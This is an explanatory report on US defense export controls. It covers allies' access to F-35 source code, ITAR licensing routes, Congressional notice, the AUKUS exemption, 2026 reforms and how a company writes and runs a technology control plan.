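*Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025) reports that Britain, Italy and Japan still lacked full access to the F-35's source code in June 2025. By then the allies' concern had shifted from convenience to whether they could rely on the United States. There were rumors that the jet had a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable it remotely. *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"* (Thubron) reports that these rumors have since been dismissed as fiction, but a partner without the source code has limited ways to check this itself. Having the code would help if the partner could also compile it and confirm that the result matched the program on its jets.

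A kill switch would hardly be needed to degrade a partner's fleet over time. RUSI's *Will Lockheed’s F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025), a comment from a British defense think tank, says many customers depend on mission data files. Without current files, a jet can still fly, but it may mislabel or miss a new air-defense radar.

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defense, said in a radio interview that it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, but declined to elaborate. Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners said that independent researchers cannot buy an F-35 to look for weaknesses, as they can with a phone. Thubron adds that a successful jailbreak would probably end the country's future upgrades. It would not provide spare parts either, and Fakti cites analysts who expect that the jets would soon be grounded without American supplies.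 Source code would likewise let the Netherlands repair its software but not replace a worn-out engine part.

The American case for refusal rests mainly on the two harms in the annexes. F-35 operators share most of their software, so a theft from one partner could expose the jets of all the others, including those of the United States, and every additional copy of the source code gives spies another target. Washington can make this argument without distrusting Britain. The argument is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's formal finding that Britain can protect the technology it buys about as well as the US government can. But that finding covers only the items in a particular sale, and the compiled software in a missile jammer reveals far less than the F-35's source code would.

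The US government also may not have owned the rights to release some of what the partners wanted. Defense Daily's *F-35 Program and Lockheed Martin Look for Way Forward on Data Rights* reported that the government had to negotiate with Lockheed Martin for the technical data and software it needed to maintain the jet.

The allies have the stronger argument on adaptation and repair, since they may urgently need a change when American programmers have other priorities. Mission data laboratories meet part of that need while keeping the source code under American control, and Israel's arrangement shows that the United States can go further without releasing the code. Both arrangements still depend on American cooperation, and partners cannot always see how the shared program is progressing. In 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of the annual US report on F-35 production and modernization for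 the first time in two decades. Britain had not seen the report by September (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*).

The United States is avoiding the problem with its next fighter, the Boeing F-47, by developing it without foreign partners. FlightGlobal's *The last globalized fighter* attributes that decision partly to a desire to protect sensitive technology.

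## Getting the transfer approved: licenses, agreements and exemptions

Permission to export a program does not normally include permission to help anyone use it. A company therefore chooses its form of approval according to what it will do for the foreign party as well as what it will send. The Ohio company has five main routes:

| Route | What it authorizes | When it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-5 license | A permanent export of the unclassified items or data described in the application | Poland buys the compiled tracker and its manual and needs no further help |
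| Technical assistance agreement (TAA) | Defense services and technical data for named foreign parties | The company's engineers will train Polish programmers and fix bugs for several years |
| Manufacturing license agreement (MLA) | Production of defense articles abroad, with the know-how to do it | A Polish factory will build the camera that contains the tracker |
| Government-to-government sale | A sale by the US government, which usually buys from the company | Poland wants the US military to supply the drone, the tracker and the training together |
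| Exemption | A transfer without a license, if it meets every condition | The company sends the tracker to an approved British firm |

According to the State Department's *Guidelines for Preparing Agreements* (2022), a company needs an agreement rather than a license if it will furnish a defense service, transfer manufacturing know-how or production rights, or set up a distribution point abroad. Hardware that supports the work normally travels under separate licenses: a DSP-5 if it will stay abroad, a DSP-73 if it will come back, or a DSP-85 if it is classified. Companies also use the DSP-5 form to submit agreements, but then it is only a cover sheet and authorizes nothing.

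In a government-to-government sale, the foreign government accepts a formal offer from the US government. The ITAR exempts exports that carry out such a sale, as long as they stay within the signed offer. In a commercial sale, the foreign government contracts with the company, which has to get the State Department's approval. A government sale suits a buyer that wants the US military to manage a large package of equipment, training and spare parts. A commercial sale gives the buyer more say over price and terms and suits a narrow job, such as supporting one program.

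Commercial authorizations rose 13 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to the policy news site Legis1. The next year, State decided licenses worth roughly $200 billion. IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* notes that this figure counts licensing decisions rather than deliveries, and a company may ship less than its license allows.

### A support contract in Italy

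Suppose the Ohio company also makes a program that turns a ground radar's raw echoes into aircraft tracks. The Italian air force already uses the program and wants five years of support, which the company will provide through an Italian contractor for $30 million.

A DSP-5 license would not fit, because most of the money pays for engineers' help. Nobody will manufacture anything in Italy, so the company does not need an MLA. The exemption for maintaining NATO countries' equipment looks more promising, but it excludes documentation on the details of software, and the contractor will need some of that to trace faults. The company applies for a TAA. In plain words, its scope might read:

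> The Ohio company will help the Italian contractor install, test, troubleshoot and maintain version 4 of the radar-processing program on one named model of ground radar. The Italian air force uses these radars to watch Italian airspace. The company will supply the compiled program, manuals, interface documents, listed test equipment, and bug fixes that restore existing functions. It will train the contractor's engineers and the air force's operators. All of this work will take place in the United States or Italy. The company will not supply source code, design methods or new functions. The contractor may not pass the material to subcontractors.

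The draft names a version and a radar model because DDTC approves only the specific items, systems and platforms that an agreement identifies. The State Department considers "family of systems" too vague, and warns that phrases like "including but not limited to" may not authorize anything beyond the named items. But it accepts a representative list of small components, so the company doesn't have to list every cable.

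### Putting the agreement together

The application has two main documents. A transmittal letter, which only the US government sees, explains the deal and answers required questions. The proposed agreement is the text that the company and its foreign partners will sign.

The Italian contractor is a "foreign licensee" and signs the agreement. The air force can be an end user without signing, but the agreement must identify it and the radar. Any subcontractor that will receive the material is a "sublicensee" and needs approval too. The agreement also states which other nationalities among the contractor's employees may have access.

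The agreement defines its territory by listing every country where a transfer will take place, including countries where the parties will only hold technical meetings. A company has to list NATO members individually instead of writing "NATO," because the alliance's membership can change.

**Value.** The company estimates the value of its technical data and services over the whole term, then adds any hardware on the Munitions List. The Italian contract might break down like this:

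| Component | Value | Amount counted for notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Technical data and defense services | $26 million | $26 million |
| Test equipment the contractor will keep | $3 million | $3 million |
| Test equipment the company will bring home | $1 million | $0 |
| Total | $30 million | $29 million |

Because the sale is worth more than $500,000, the company must also make a statement about political contributions, fees and commissions connected with it. State has proposed raising that threshold to $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Offers Slimmer Paperwork for Arms Deals*. The Italian contract would far exceed both figures.

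A company may ask for an agreement to last up to ten years, counted from the current calendar year. To avoid a rush of renewals, State assigns the month of expiry by the first letter of the company's registered name. For example, agreements held by companies whose names begin with A or M expire in March.

**Required clauses.** Section 124.7 of the ITAR requires the agreement to describe the hardware, the assistance and data, the term and the territory. Section 124.8 adds six clauses that the company must copy word for word. In substance, they provide that:

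1. The agreement cannot take effect, change or continue past its term without State's written approval.
2. US export laws, and the government's actions under them, apply to the agreement.
3. The agreement does not alter the parties' obligations under earlier contracts with the US government.
4. The US government is not liable if the deal infringes someone's patent or other proprietary rights.
5. Nobody may transfer the data or services, or anything made from them, to another foreign person without authorization.
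6. The clauses that concern the US government bind the parties even after the agreement ends.

The last two let the United States control what the contractor does later. If the contractor uses the company's technical data to write a test program, it needs authorization to give that program to a German firm, even ten years after the support contract ends.

Clauses copied from an old agreement can be out of date. The State Department amended the fifth clause in 2024 to refer also to the exemption for Australia and Britain, and the template in the 2022 guidelines predates that change. The department says a company that wants to use the exemption for items covered by an older agreement can update the clause through a minor amendment.

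Ordinary business terms go in a separate contract. State does not want prices, delivery penalties or references to Italian law in the agreement, which is a US export authorization. Under the standard template, the agreement prevails if the two documents conflict.

**Nontransfer certificates.** For some exports, the applicant, the foreign consignee and the foreign end user must also sign Form DSP-83, in which the foreign parties promise not to pass the item on without US approval. Under an agreement, this applies to classified technical data and to data for manufacturing significant military equipment abroad. The Italian agreement involves neither. But Legal 500 notes that exports of significant military equipment under a license generally need the form too, so the company would have to check whether each piece of test equipment falls into that category.

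### Review and provisos

State's regional and policy bureaus consider whether the transfer suits US foreign policy, while the Pentagon reviews it separately. Officials also check the end user. The transmittal letter must disclose whether the deal involves stealth technology or critical program information, which anti-tamper measures protect. If it does, the company must report whether the responsible military service has reviewed the request.

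Officials often approve an application with conditions, or **provisos**. For the Italian agreement, DDTC might forbid the company to discuss how the program performs under jamming, or require it to remove a chapter from the maintenance manual. The electronic form automatically shows a term of 48 months, whatever the parties requested, but the first proviso in every approved agreement sets the actual expiry date.

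Some provisos require changes to the agreement. State therefore recommends that the foreign parties read the draft before the company submits it, but sign only after approval. If the Italian contractor signed earlier, it might agree to a text that DDTC then required the company to change.

A company that finds a proviso unworkable can ask DDTC to reconsider it. The request identifies the proviso by number and repeats the agreement's original scope. Suppose the ban on discussing jamming prevented engineers from explaining a false alarm that appears only when another radar is nearby. The company could propose narrowing the ban to deliberate attacks, so that engineers could discuss accidental interference. It would have to follow the original proviso while DDTC considered the request.

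### When Congress must hear about it

State must notify Congress before it approves the largest commercial sales. The thresholds depend on the buyer and on whether the sale includes "major defense equipment," which is significant military equipment with especially high development or production costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), updated in March, gives these figures:

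| Buyer | Major defense equipment | Other defense articles and services | Notice before the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | $25 million | $100 million | 15 days |
| Other countries | $14 million | $50 million | 30 days |

The Italian contract counts as $29 million and includes no major defense equipment, so it falls below the $100 million threshold for notifying Congress. If the company were selling Italy a $29 million radar that qualified as major defense equipment, State would have to notify Congress. State must also notify Congress of any agreement to manufacture significant military equipment abroad, whatever its value.

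Later increases also count toward the threshold, so the Italian agreement could begin at $30 million and cross it years later through amendments. A batch of past notices from the State Department (2026) includes one from July 2025 for an amendment to an existing license, worth $100 million or more.

Under a practice known as tiered review, State usually tells the foreign affairs committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before formal notice, depending on the system and destination. If a member objects strongly and places a hold, State generally does not proceed to formal notice, although the law allows it to.

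Congress has never blocked a sale through the joint resolution of disapproval that the Arms Export Control Act provides. In 2019 both houses passed three such resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The Congressional Research Service says strong opposition during consultations has nonetheless changed the timing and contents of some sales. The president can skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used this power in March 2026 to approve bombs for Israel and four sales to the Emirates, including a missile-defense radar.

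A software upgrade can require the administration to report a sale to Congress again. If the seller improves an item before delivery so that its technology is more sensitive than the original notice described, the administration must report the change at least 45 days before delivery. This duty lasts for ten years after the notice and covers both commercial and government sales. Because the test is sensitivity, a small code change could require a report when an expensive hardware repair would not.

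A House bill would raise many of the Act's dollar thresholds, some to $30 million, according to Congress.wiki's *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025*. The lower thresholds still applied when the Congressional Research Service updated its report.

### Signing, changing and ending the agreement

After approval, the company makes any changes that the provisos require, and the parties sign. The agreement takes effect when the last party signs. The company then has 30 days to give DDTC a signed copy, and must tell DDTC before it first sends technical data or provides services. If the parties decide not to sign, the company has 60 days to report this.

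The parties may still find that the agreement does not cover what they need. Three requests could plausibly arise in Italy:

In the second year, the air force asks the company to make the program detect small drones. The radar, customer and contractor are the same, but this is a new function and the agreement covers only fixes that restore existing ones. The company therefore needs an amendment before its engineers discuss the design with the Italians.

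In the third year, the air force takes one of its radars to Latvia for a NATO exercise and asks for an engineer to go along. The agreement authorizes transfers only in the United States and Italy, so the company now has to request authorization for Latvia. It could have listed likely deployment countries at the start.

In the fourth year, the contractor wants a small software firm in Turin to sort through its bug reports, which include technical data. The firm is Italian and would work for the same customer, but the agreement does not allow subcontractors. DDTC would have to approve the firm as a sublicensee, and the firm would then have to sign a nondisclosure agreement containing the clauses that protect US control. The Ohio company would keep a copy for five years after the main agreement expired.

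These requests all come from people who already work on the project and are trying to do their jobs. None involves an obvious misuse of the software, and the company's engineers may not realize that they need to ask.

For a major amendment, the company resubmits the whole agreement with the changes in bold. To raise only the agreement's value, it needs just a new transmittal letter, unless the increase requires notice to Congress. A company can include a clause in the original agreement that lets it add approved sublicensees later without collecting everyone's signature again. With that clause, the Ohio company would still need DDTC's approval for the Turin firm, but only the Ohio company would have to sign the amendment.

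The company may make minor changes without approval, such as correcting a typing error, removing a party or adding another of the contractor's offices in Italy, as long as it files the revised agreement within 30 days. But if a foreign company bought the Italian contractor, the Ohio company could not treat this as just a change of name, and would generally need DDTC's approval.

A company that wants to extend its agreement should apply at least 60 days before it expires. If the company is letting the agreement end, it must notify DDTC at least 30 days beforehand and report any rights or flow of data that will continue on the foreign side.

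### License-free trade with Australia and Britain

The company might avoid most of this work if its customer were Britain's air force. Section 126.7 of the ITAR lets companies and governments in the United States, Australia and Britain trade many defense articles and services without a license. Congress called for the exemption in its fiscal 2024 defense act to support AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. The State Department (2024) created it through an interim rule in August 2024 and issued the final version on December 30, 2025.

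A transfer qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is to or within the physical territory of the three countries.
- Every party is an eligible US company registered with DDTC, a national government department or agency, or an **Authorized User**, meaning an Australian or British body that the governments have vetted and DDTC lists.
- The item or service is not on the **Excluded Technology List**.
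- Its value does not exceed the limits that trigger notice to Congress, and it does not involve manufacturing significant military equipment abroad.
- The sender includes the ITAR's standard notice about where the item may go.

By the end of 2025, more than 700 Australian and British organizations had become Authorized Users. Their status can change, and the State Department makes exporters responsible for checking the list of users for updates. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises checking it before using the exemption. If the British equivalent of the Italian contractor brought in a subcontractor that was not on the list, the exemption would not cover transfers to that subcontractor.

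The exemption can cover classified items, and it removes the need for a DSP-83. The value limit applies to each shipment rather than to the whole contract, so a British support contract worth $150 million could qualify if the company delivered the work in smaller transfers.

#### What the exemption leaves out

The Excluded Technology List covers some of the most sensitive items in the Munitions List, including certain missile technology, anti-tamper technology and classified intelligence systems. State checked license requests for Australia and Britain over three months and found that the list would have barred about 18 percent of them from the exemption. It decided those requests in an average of 16.6 days. That is some evidence that the list causes only short delays, but State was expediting every application for the two countries at the time. It has since gone back to expediting only exports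 that cannot use an exemption.

The list can apply even when no American technology leaves the country. One commenter described an American firm that would advise Australia's defense department on an intelligence system covered by Category XI(b), using only classified information that Australia supplied. State replied that the firm still needs approval if the service itself is classified and directly relates to a classified Category XI(b) item, because the United States also regulates how its people use their expertise. State added that using classified information does not by itself make a service classified, so the firm might still qualify for the exemption.

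The list's anti-tamper entry does not exclude an item that already has the excluded features installed to protect it. A company can therefore send a radar processor protected by these features to Britain under the exemption, if no other entry excludes it.

The United States also controls later transfers. If an Authorized User in Britain builds a product from American technical data received under the exemption, the product remains subject to US retransfer rules. The British firm may send it to another eligible party in Australia, but would need separate authorization to sell it to Italy.

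#### What the final rule added

The interim rule's exemption did not cover British or Australian deployments outside the three countries. Commenters asked State to extend it to them. State said the law did not allow that, but it added a separate exemption for moving items originally exported under a license or other approval. Contractors using the separate exemption must be under contract with one of the three countries' forces and either embedded with them or operating alongside them. The purpose of the move must be to support those forces on site or to bring the equipment back afterward.

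A British contractor could take a licensed radar processor to Latvia to support British troops without asking DDTC first, if the other conditions were met. The Ohio company would need an amendment to send technical data to Latvia for the Italian air force.

Other commenters wanted State to include Canada or other allies in the exemption. State declined, partly because Congress had written it for Australia and Britain only. Canada has its own, older exemption with different conditions. Another commenter suggested a general license for onward transfers to NATO countries and other close partners. State rejected this too, but less than a year later it announced plans for a general license of its own.

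### The 2026 reforms

When State announced the results of its 90-day sprint in November 2026, it combined rules already in force with others that it had only proposed or planned. In early December, the main changes stood as follows:

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Final exemption rule for Australia and Britain | In force since December 30, 2025 |
| Updated policies for Ethiopia and Somalia | In force since September 18, 2026 |
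| Removal of Syria from the list of proscribed countries | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Looser controls on some uncrewed underwater vehicles | In force since October 19, 2026 |
| General license for trusted partners | Planned |
| Presumption of approval for applications without administrative errors | Planned |
| 50-day target for license decisions, down from 60 | Planned |
| Higher thresholds for reporting commissions and contributions | Proposed |

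One change already in force makes a vehicle's software more important to its classification. According to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026), the revised entry covers long-range uncrewed vessels of up to 8,000 pounds only if their navigation can do more than follow waypoints, hold position and avoid collisions. A more capable navigation program could therefore bring a small commercial vessel under the ITAR.

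The **general license** would approve certain transfers to trusted governments in advance, so companies would not have to apply for each one. DDTC has already tried a smaller version. PolicyRisk's *Redirecting Defense Gear?* (2026) describes a pilot program that could authorize some transfers of defense articles to parties chosen in advance. Fleet White, the assistant secretary of state for political-military affairs, said the exemptions for Australia and Britain grew out of a similar mechanism, according to The Korea Times' *US eyes license-free transfers of some defense items with S. Korea* (2026).

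On December 3, White said he hoped to introduce the general license in about a month. *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reported that the State Department was still working out how to formalize it. White also hoped that South Korea could start receiving "less sensitive, more routine" items without individual licenses in the coming months, especially for shipbuilding. But the November announcement named no eligible countries or equipment. *ITAR general license* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that White suggested the United States and South Korea might begin with something short of a full general license.

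The general license probably would not replace the Italian agreement, even if Italy qualified. State described the license as covering "defense articles," and most of the Italian contract is for defense services. The license might cover a spare processor or a new copy of the compiled program, but the engineers who install and explain it would still need a TAA.

The **presumption of approval** could matter more for such agreements, depending on which applications qualify. State has tied it to applications without administrative deficiencies, so a missing clause or an incomplete address could make an application ineligible. The presumption would not guarantee approval, and State says none of the reforms bypass legal requirements. Large sales would still go to Congress.

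The 50-day target is longer than the deadlines Congress has already set for Australia, Britain and Canada. For those countries, State has 30 days to decide expedited applications related to government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others. The new target would apply only where "practicable," and applications would not be approved automatically after 50 days, according to IANS.

A deadline can also encourage officials to reject or return difficult applications instead of resolving them. One commenter on the Australia and Britain rule raised this concern and asked that a more senior official decide every rejection. State refused, saying that it had never rejected applications because a deadline was near and did not plan to. It also said that the licensing director already reviews every proposed denial, and that a second review is meant to save applications that officials would otherwise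 return. To judge whether these reviews work under the new target, companies would need to know the average processing time, how many applications State returned, and how many it approved with provisos that made the work impossible.

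## Writing and running a technology control plan

The Italian agreement states what the Ohio company may share and with whom. The company's technology control plan (TCP) sets out which engineers can open which folders, who accompanies a visitor through the test laboratory, and what happens to the files when the contract ends, none of which the agreement settles.

A technology control plan does not authorize exports by itself. If a company's plan lists an Indian engineer on a work visa as a user of a radar program's source code, but DDTC has not approved that access, letting the engineer read the code is still an unauthorized export. The *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021), which DTSA, the Pentagon's technology security office, wrote for space projects, require a company to state in its plan that the license prevails wherever the plan and the license conflict.

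### When a plan is required

The ITAR does not require every exporter to have a TCP. For license applicants with foreign persons working at facilities cleared for classified information, supplying a plan "will facilitate processing," according to section 126.13(c) as reproduced in LegalFix's *Required information*. An applicant without a plan may wait longer but has not violated that section.

Binding duties come from other rules and from individual licenses:

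| Situation | Is a plan required? | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractor under one of four foreign-ownership arrangements | Yes | The agency that oversees its clearance, usually DCSA |
| Other cleared contractor | If that agency considers one appropriate | The same agency |
| License with a proviso that calls for a plan | Yes | For space projects, DTSA |
| Satellite launch in, or by nationals of, a country that is neither in NATO nor a major non-NATO ally | Yes | The Pentagon, and the National Security Agency for encryption |
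| University research under the ITAR | Often, under the university's own policy | The university's export control office |
| Uncleared company whose license has no such proviso | No, but it is good practice | The company itself |

The first row would apply if an Italian group bought the Ohio company and the company wanted to keep a security clearance. The industrial security rules in eCFR offer several ways to limit a foreign owner's influence. Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, American citizens cast the owner's votes. A special security agreement lets a controlling owner keep minority representation on the board, and a security control agreement covers an owner with a board seat but no control. All four arrangements require a TCP, and none is final until the government approves the plans it requires.

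These companies also need an electronic communications plan, with a diagram of the networks they share with the foreign parent and the networks the parent cannot reach. Each year the chair of the board's security committee must report every breach of the arrangement, including accidental ones.

The security rules and the ITAR also restrict different groups of people. Under the ITAR, a green-card holder may read the radar program's source code. But a cleared company's TCP has to cover everyone who is not a US citizen, because non-citizens can see classified information only in rare cases. The U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan* makes the same point about refugees and others with protected status.

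The Army also describes a wider duty than the table does. It says that any cleared facility that employed foreign nationals or hosted them for long visits needed a plan, unless the government accepted the facility's existing security documents instead. Its guidance cites an older edition of the security manual and describes § 126.13 as a requirement, which is stronger than the section's own wording. A cleared company with foreign staff should ask DCSA before deciding it doesn't need a plan.

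Universities usually need a plan when a project falls outside the fundamental research exclusion. At Ohio University, the export control officer and the lead researcher write the plan together, and it lists every participant's nationality (*Technology Control Plan (TCP)*). The University of Oregon's *Technology Control Plans* presents the plan as a way for foreign researchers to take part in a project, because colleagues can easily tell which items to withhold from them.

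### Space launches and Pentagon monitors

The strictest plans concern satellites. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires special controls when a company exports a satellite on the Munitions List, or related services, for a launch outside NATO and the major non-NATO allies. The company must discuss drafts of its transfer and encryption plans with the Pentagon and the National Security Agency before applying for a license. The State Department can impose the same controls on launches in allied countries and on other exports.

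DTSA uses three controls in these cases: the plan, a review of technical documents before the company sends them, and monitors who attend meetings. The company cannot export anything until DTSA has approved its plan. It must then give notice of each event so that DTSA can assign a monitor or waive the requirement:

| Event | Notice, in business days |
|---|---|
| Launch activities | 40 |
| Meeting abroad | 21 |
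| Meeting in the United States | 7 |
| Telephone or video conference | 5 |

DTSA may take up to ten business days to review a document. When the law requires monitoring for a launch, the company pays for it. The company must acknowledge in its plan that it is ultimately responsible for what happens in the meeting, including any mistakes, even when a monitor is present.

The monitors are there to stop American engineers from helping another country improve its rockets, which can happen in ordinary conversation. DTSA wants companies to train their staff not to ask foreign partners leading questions such as "Have you considered…?" An engineer who asks whether a foreign launch team has considered a stiffer bracket has suggested a solution. The engineer should instead ask how the team is meeting the requirement.

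A failed launch creates the same risk, since working out why a rocket crashed can show its builders how to fix it. Americans need separate approval to join the investigation, even if they already had a license to export the satellite, and Pentagon officials must monitor the work. A company also cannot use an exemption to send technical data to its insurers.

None of this applies to the Italian radar contract unless DDTC adds a proviso. But the DTSA guidelines cover meetings, documents and visitors in more detail than the ITAR does, so a company can borrow from them for other projects.

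### Listing the material and the people

The company first has to decide how finely to sort its files. Labeling every file separately lets more people work on the uncontrolled parts of a project, but it depends on thousands of correct labels. Treating the whole project as controlled is simpler, but it keeps some staff away from uncontrolled code. For software, sorting by folder or repository (the shared store where programmers keep code and its past versions) is a practical compromise.

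The Ohio company uses three groups. The *source set* contains the radar program's source code and design notes, which must not go to Italy. The *Italian set* contains what the agreement lets the company send, such as the compiled program and its manuals. The *commercial set* contains an air-traffic display that the company sells to civilian airports. The display falls under the EAR, and the company has confirmed that it needs no license for India. The inventory is failing if engineers often have to ask which group a file belongs to, or if a folder called "miscellaneous" keeps growing.

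The plan then names each person and the authorization that covers them. Nobody can check a visitor's name against a general entry such as "Italian contractor staff." The older government template *Sample Technology Control Plan (TCP)* also has companies list the specific information that foreign nationals may receive. The Army suggests keeping one general plan and attaching a separate sheet for each foreign employee or visitor, so a new arrival does not require a new plan.

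Each entry needs a review date because a person's legal status can change, for example when an employee gets a green card. DTSA's guidelines treat a US citizen who works for a foreign company as a foreign person for export purposes, so an American who works for the Italian contractor should be listed with its foreign staff.

A list that is older than the company's staff directory is probably wrong. So is one from which nobody has ever removed a name.

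### Rooms, visitors and meetings

A company can keep foreign visitors out of controlled areas, escort them, or cover what they must not see. Keeping them out is most reliable, but it may be impractical in a laboratory that serves several customers. An escort has to know what the visitor may see, and a screen or partition works only if someone has checked the view from everywhere the visitor will stand.

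DTSA asks for floor plans that mark the card readers, emergency exits and areas where visitors may walk alone. The company must also explain how its badges distinguish foreign visitors, and what staff should do if they find someone with an "escort required" badge without an escort. In an earlier edition, *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2015), DTSA also asks how close foreign partners who work at an American site for months may stand to the work, and whether they may enter outside business hours.

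A company seeking a license for a plant visit must send DDTC the details of the proposed discussions so that officials can assess the technical data (eCFR).

Each meeting needs someone to chair it. Under the DTSA guidelines, the chair carries a copy of the license and a list of documents approved for release, and everyone signs a roster with their nationality and employer. The chair must also have a way to handle latecomers. If an unlisted subcontractor from Turin joined halfway through a call between the Ohio company and its Italian partner, the engineers would have to stop the technical discussion until the chair had checked the agreement.

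Staff may not be following these written controls in practice if they prop open the laboratory door in hot weather, if escorts leave visitors alone while they take phone calls, or if rosters list fewer people than were in the room.

### Marking, briefings and records

Marking a document lets later readers know that it is controlled. DTSA's model puts the license number, a unique document number and a warning against retransfer on the first page, with a shorter notice at the bottom of every page. Companies that copy the wording should update the citation, because the model uses § 120.10, the old section number for the definition of technical data.

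Software is harder to mark. The company can put a notice at the top of each source file and in the name of the repository, but a programmer who copies ten lines into an email does not copy the notice with them. The company can mark the compiled program by putting the notice in the installer and the manual. If it marked everything as controlled to be safe, staff would soon stop taking the labels seriously.

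Briefings cover information that can't be marked, such as what people say in conversation. DTSA recommends training twice a year, with extra sessions after a violation or a change to the license. Its topics include not discussing controlled data in hotel lobbies, taxis and restaurants. Co-workers need briefings as well as the foreign employee, because they could disclose something by mistake. The Army requires them to acknowledge the plan too. In the government template, foreign staff also sign a promise not to pass on what they learn.

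The company needs one log of what it sends abroad and another of who opens files in the United States. For exports, DTSA's minimum is a record of what the company sent, when and to whom. The access log should include refused attempts, which can reveal a confused employee or poorly set access limits before anything leaks. UMBC, a university in Maryland, has a form for certifying each year that staff are following the plan. A signed form is easy to collect but is weak evidence of compliance, because people often don't know that they have broken a rule.

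A better audit tests the controls. The auditor can try to open the source code with an account that should have no access, then compare the plan's list of names with the permissions on the server. For the Italian contract, the auditor could pick five files from the contractor's computers and look for each one in the export log. If the company's audits never find a problem, the auditor may be checking only the paperwork.

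### The repository and its administrators

The company has to choose between separate servers for controlled code and one server with restricted folders. Separate servers cost more and make it harder to share code between products, but a single wrong setting is less likely to expose all the controlled code than on a shared server, where the folder permissions must always be correct.

Most companies with a shared server would use role-based access, where the administrator gives permission to a group, such as "radar source readers," and people get access by joining it. This is easier to check than hundreds of individual permissions, as long as new members are approved by the export control officer and not by a manager who has a reason to approve them too quickly to get a project finished.

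Access groups fail in predictable ways. An engineer moves to another project and keeps the old access, or someone adds the group "all engineering" to the radar group, and every new hire can then read the source code. Other tools on the network may also hold copies of the files. A search index can display lines from files that the user cannot open, and a build server, which compiles programs, may keep source code in a temporary folder with weaker protection. Boeing's case, described later, began with foreign employees downloading technical data from an internal library.

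Administrators are especially hard to restrict because they can usually override the groups. A technician at an outside help desk in another country who can reset an Ohio engineer's password can open whatever that engineer can. The company could hire only US persons for these jobs. It could also encrypt the controlled files and keep the keys from the administrators. Under eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the ability to access properly encrypted data is not a release, so a foreign technician may copy encrypted backups if he or she cannot decrypt them.

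Keys and passwords need as much care as the software and data they protect. The State Department explained in 2019 that a company commits a violation if it gives a foreign person a password to technical data without authorization, even if the person never logs in. Letting the person see the data may be a second violation. Companies had asked State to limit the rule to people who knew that a release would follow, as the EAR does, but State refused, so an administrator's honest mistake is no defense.

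### Encryption and the cloud

To rely on the ITAR's encryption rule, § 120.54(a)(5), for data that it sends, carries or stores abroad, a company has to meet every condition in its daily work:

| Condition | What the company may do | What would break the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The data is unclassified | Protect ordinary source code and manuals this way | Including a classified appendix |
| Encryption is continuous from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's | Encrypt files as they leave the company's network, instead of on each computer | Using a service that decrypts files on the way to scan them for viruses |
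| No third party gets the means to decrypt the data | Store files with a cloud provider and keep the keys | Letting the provider hold a key |
| The encryption meets the FIPS 140-2 standard or its successors, or is at least comparable to AES-128 | Use any of the four FIPS 140-2 levels | Replacing words with random tokens, which State declined to accept |
| The recipient is the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with authorization | Send the Italian set to the Italian contractor | Sending it to the Turin subcontractor before DDTC approves the firm |
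| Nobody sends the data from a proscribed country, or intentionally stores it in one or sends it to a person there | Let encrypted messages pass through such a country on the internet | Using an email provider that keeps its mailboxes there |

The rule also covers physical objects, so the company could mail an encrypted drive to its Italian partner on the same terms. If a foreign intelligence service intercepts the transmission, that alone does not make it an export.

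If someone without authorization decrypts a file, even long after the company sent it, State treats the original transmission as an export. An encrypted backup in Ireland therefore remains a risk as long as both the backup and its key exist. The company should destroy keys it no longer needs once it has met its duty to keep records.

Cloud customers also asked State to accept a provider's written promise that it would not store data in a proscribed country. State declined and said it would judge violations case by case. The promise is still worth getting in a contract because it may persuade State that the customer took care. However, the customer remains responsible if the provider moves the data to a proscribed country.

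The rule suits backups and file transfers much better than a working repository, because programmers need the server to search code, compare versions and build the program, which normally requires it to read the files. State rejected a request to let services decrypt data on its way to the recipient for tasks such as spell-checking. A cloud repository in Ireland that decrypts code to search it would probably fall outside the rule, even if the provider encrypts its disks well.

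The Ohio company can avoid this problem by keeping its repository in the United States. Sending technical data from one US person to another inside the country is not an export, whether or not the data is encrypted. The company must still make sure that the cloud provider's foreign employees, including those who log in from abroad to fix faults, cannot read the code. A provider may offer a service staffed only by US persons, usually at a higher price.

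### Remote work and laptops abroad

An American engineer who works on the radar program at home in Ohio exports nothing unless a foreign person, such as a roommate, reads the screen. If the same engineer logs in from Lisbon, the data becomes readable outside the United States, which is a release under the ITAR even if nobody else sees it. The exemption in § 125.4(b)(9) generally covers Americans who open technical data for their own use abroad or over their employer's private network. The company still has to know where its staff are to confirm that the exemption applies. It can block foreign logins by default and allow them for approved trips.

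For a traveler who needs a laptop, the company has three choices:

- **An empty laptop.** It contains no technical data and cannot connect to the repository. This is the safest choice for a sales trip or a vacation.
- **A locked laptop.** It contains encrypted data that the traveler will not open until they return. The encryption rule covers this, but not for a trip to a proscribed country, because the data would be stored there.
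- **A working laptop.** The traveler opens the data abroad, under the exemption or a license. The company should load only the files that the trip requires.

The engineer might take a working laptop with the Italian set on it for a repair visit to Italy. The source code would help in finding a difficult fault, but an engineer who brought it might be tempted to show it to the contractor's staff, which the agreement forbids. The engineer could instead describe the fault over an encrypted connection to a colleague in Ohio who has the code open.

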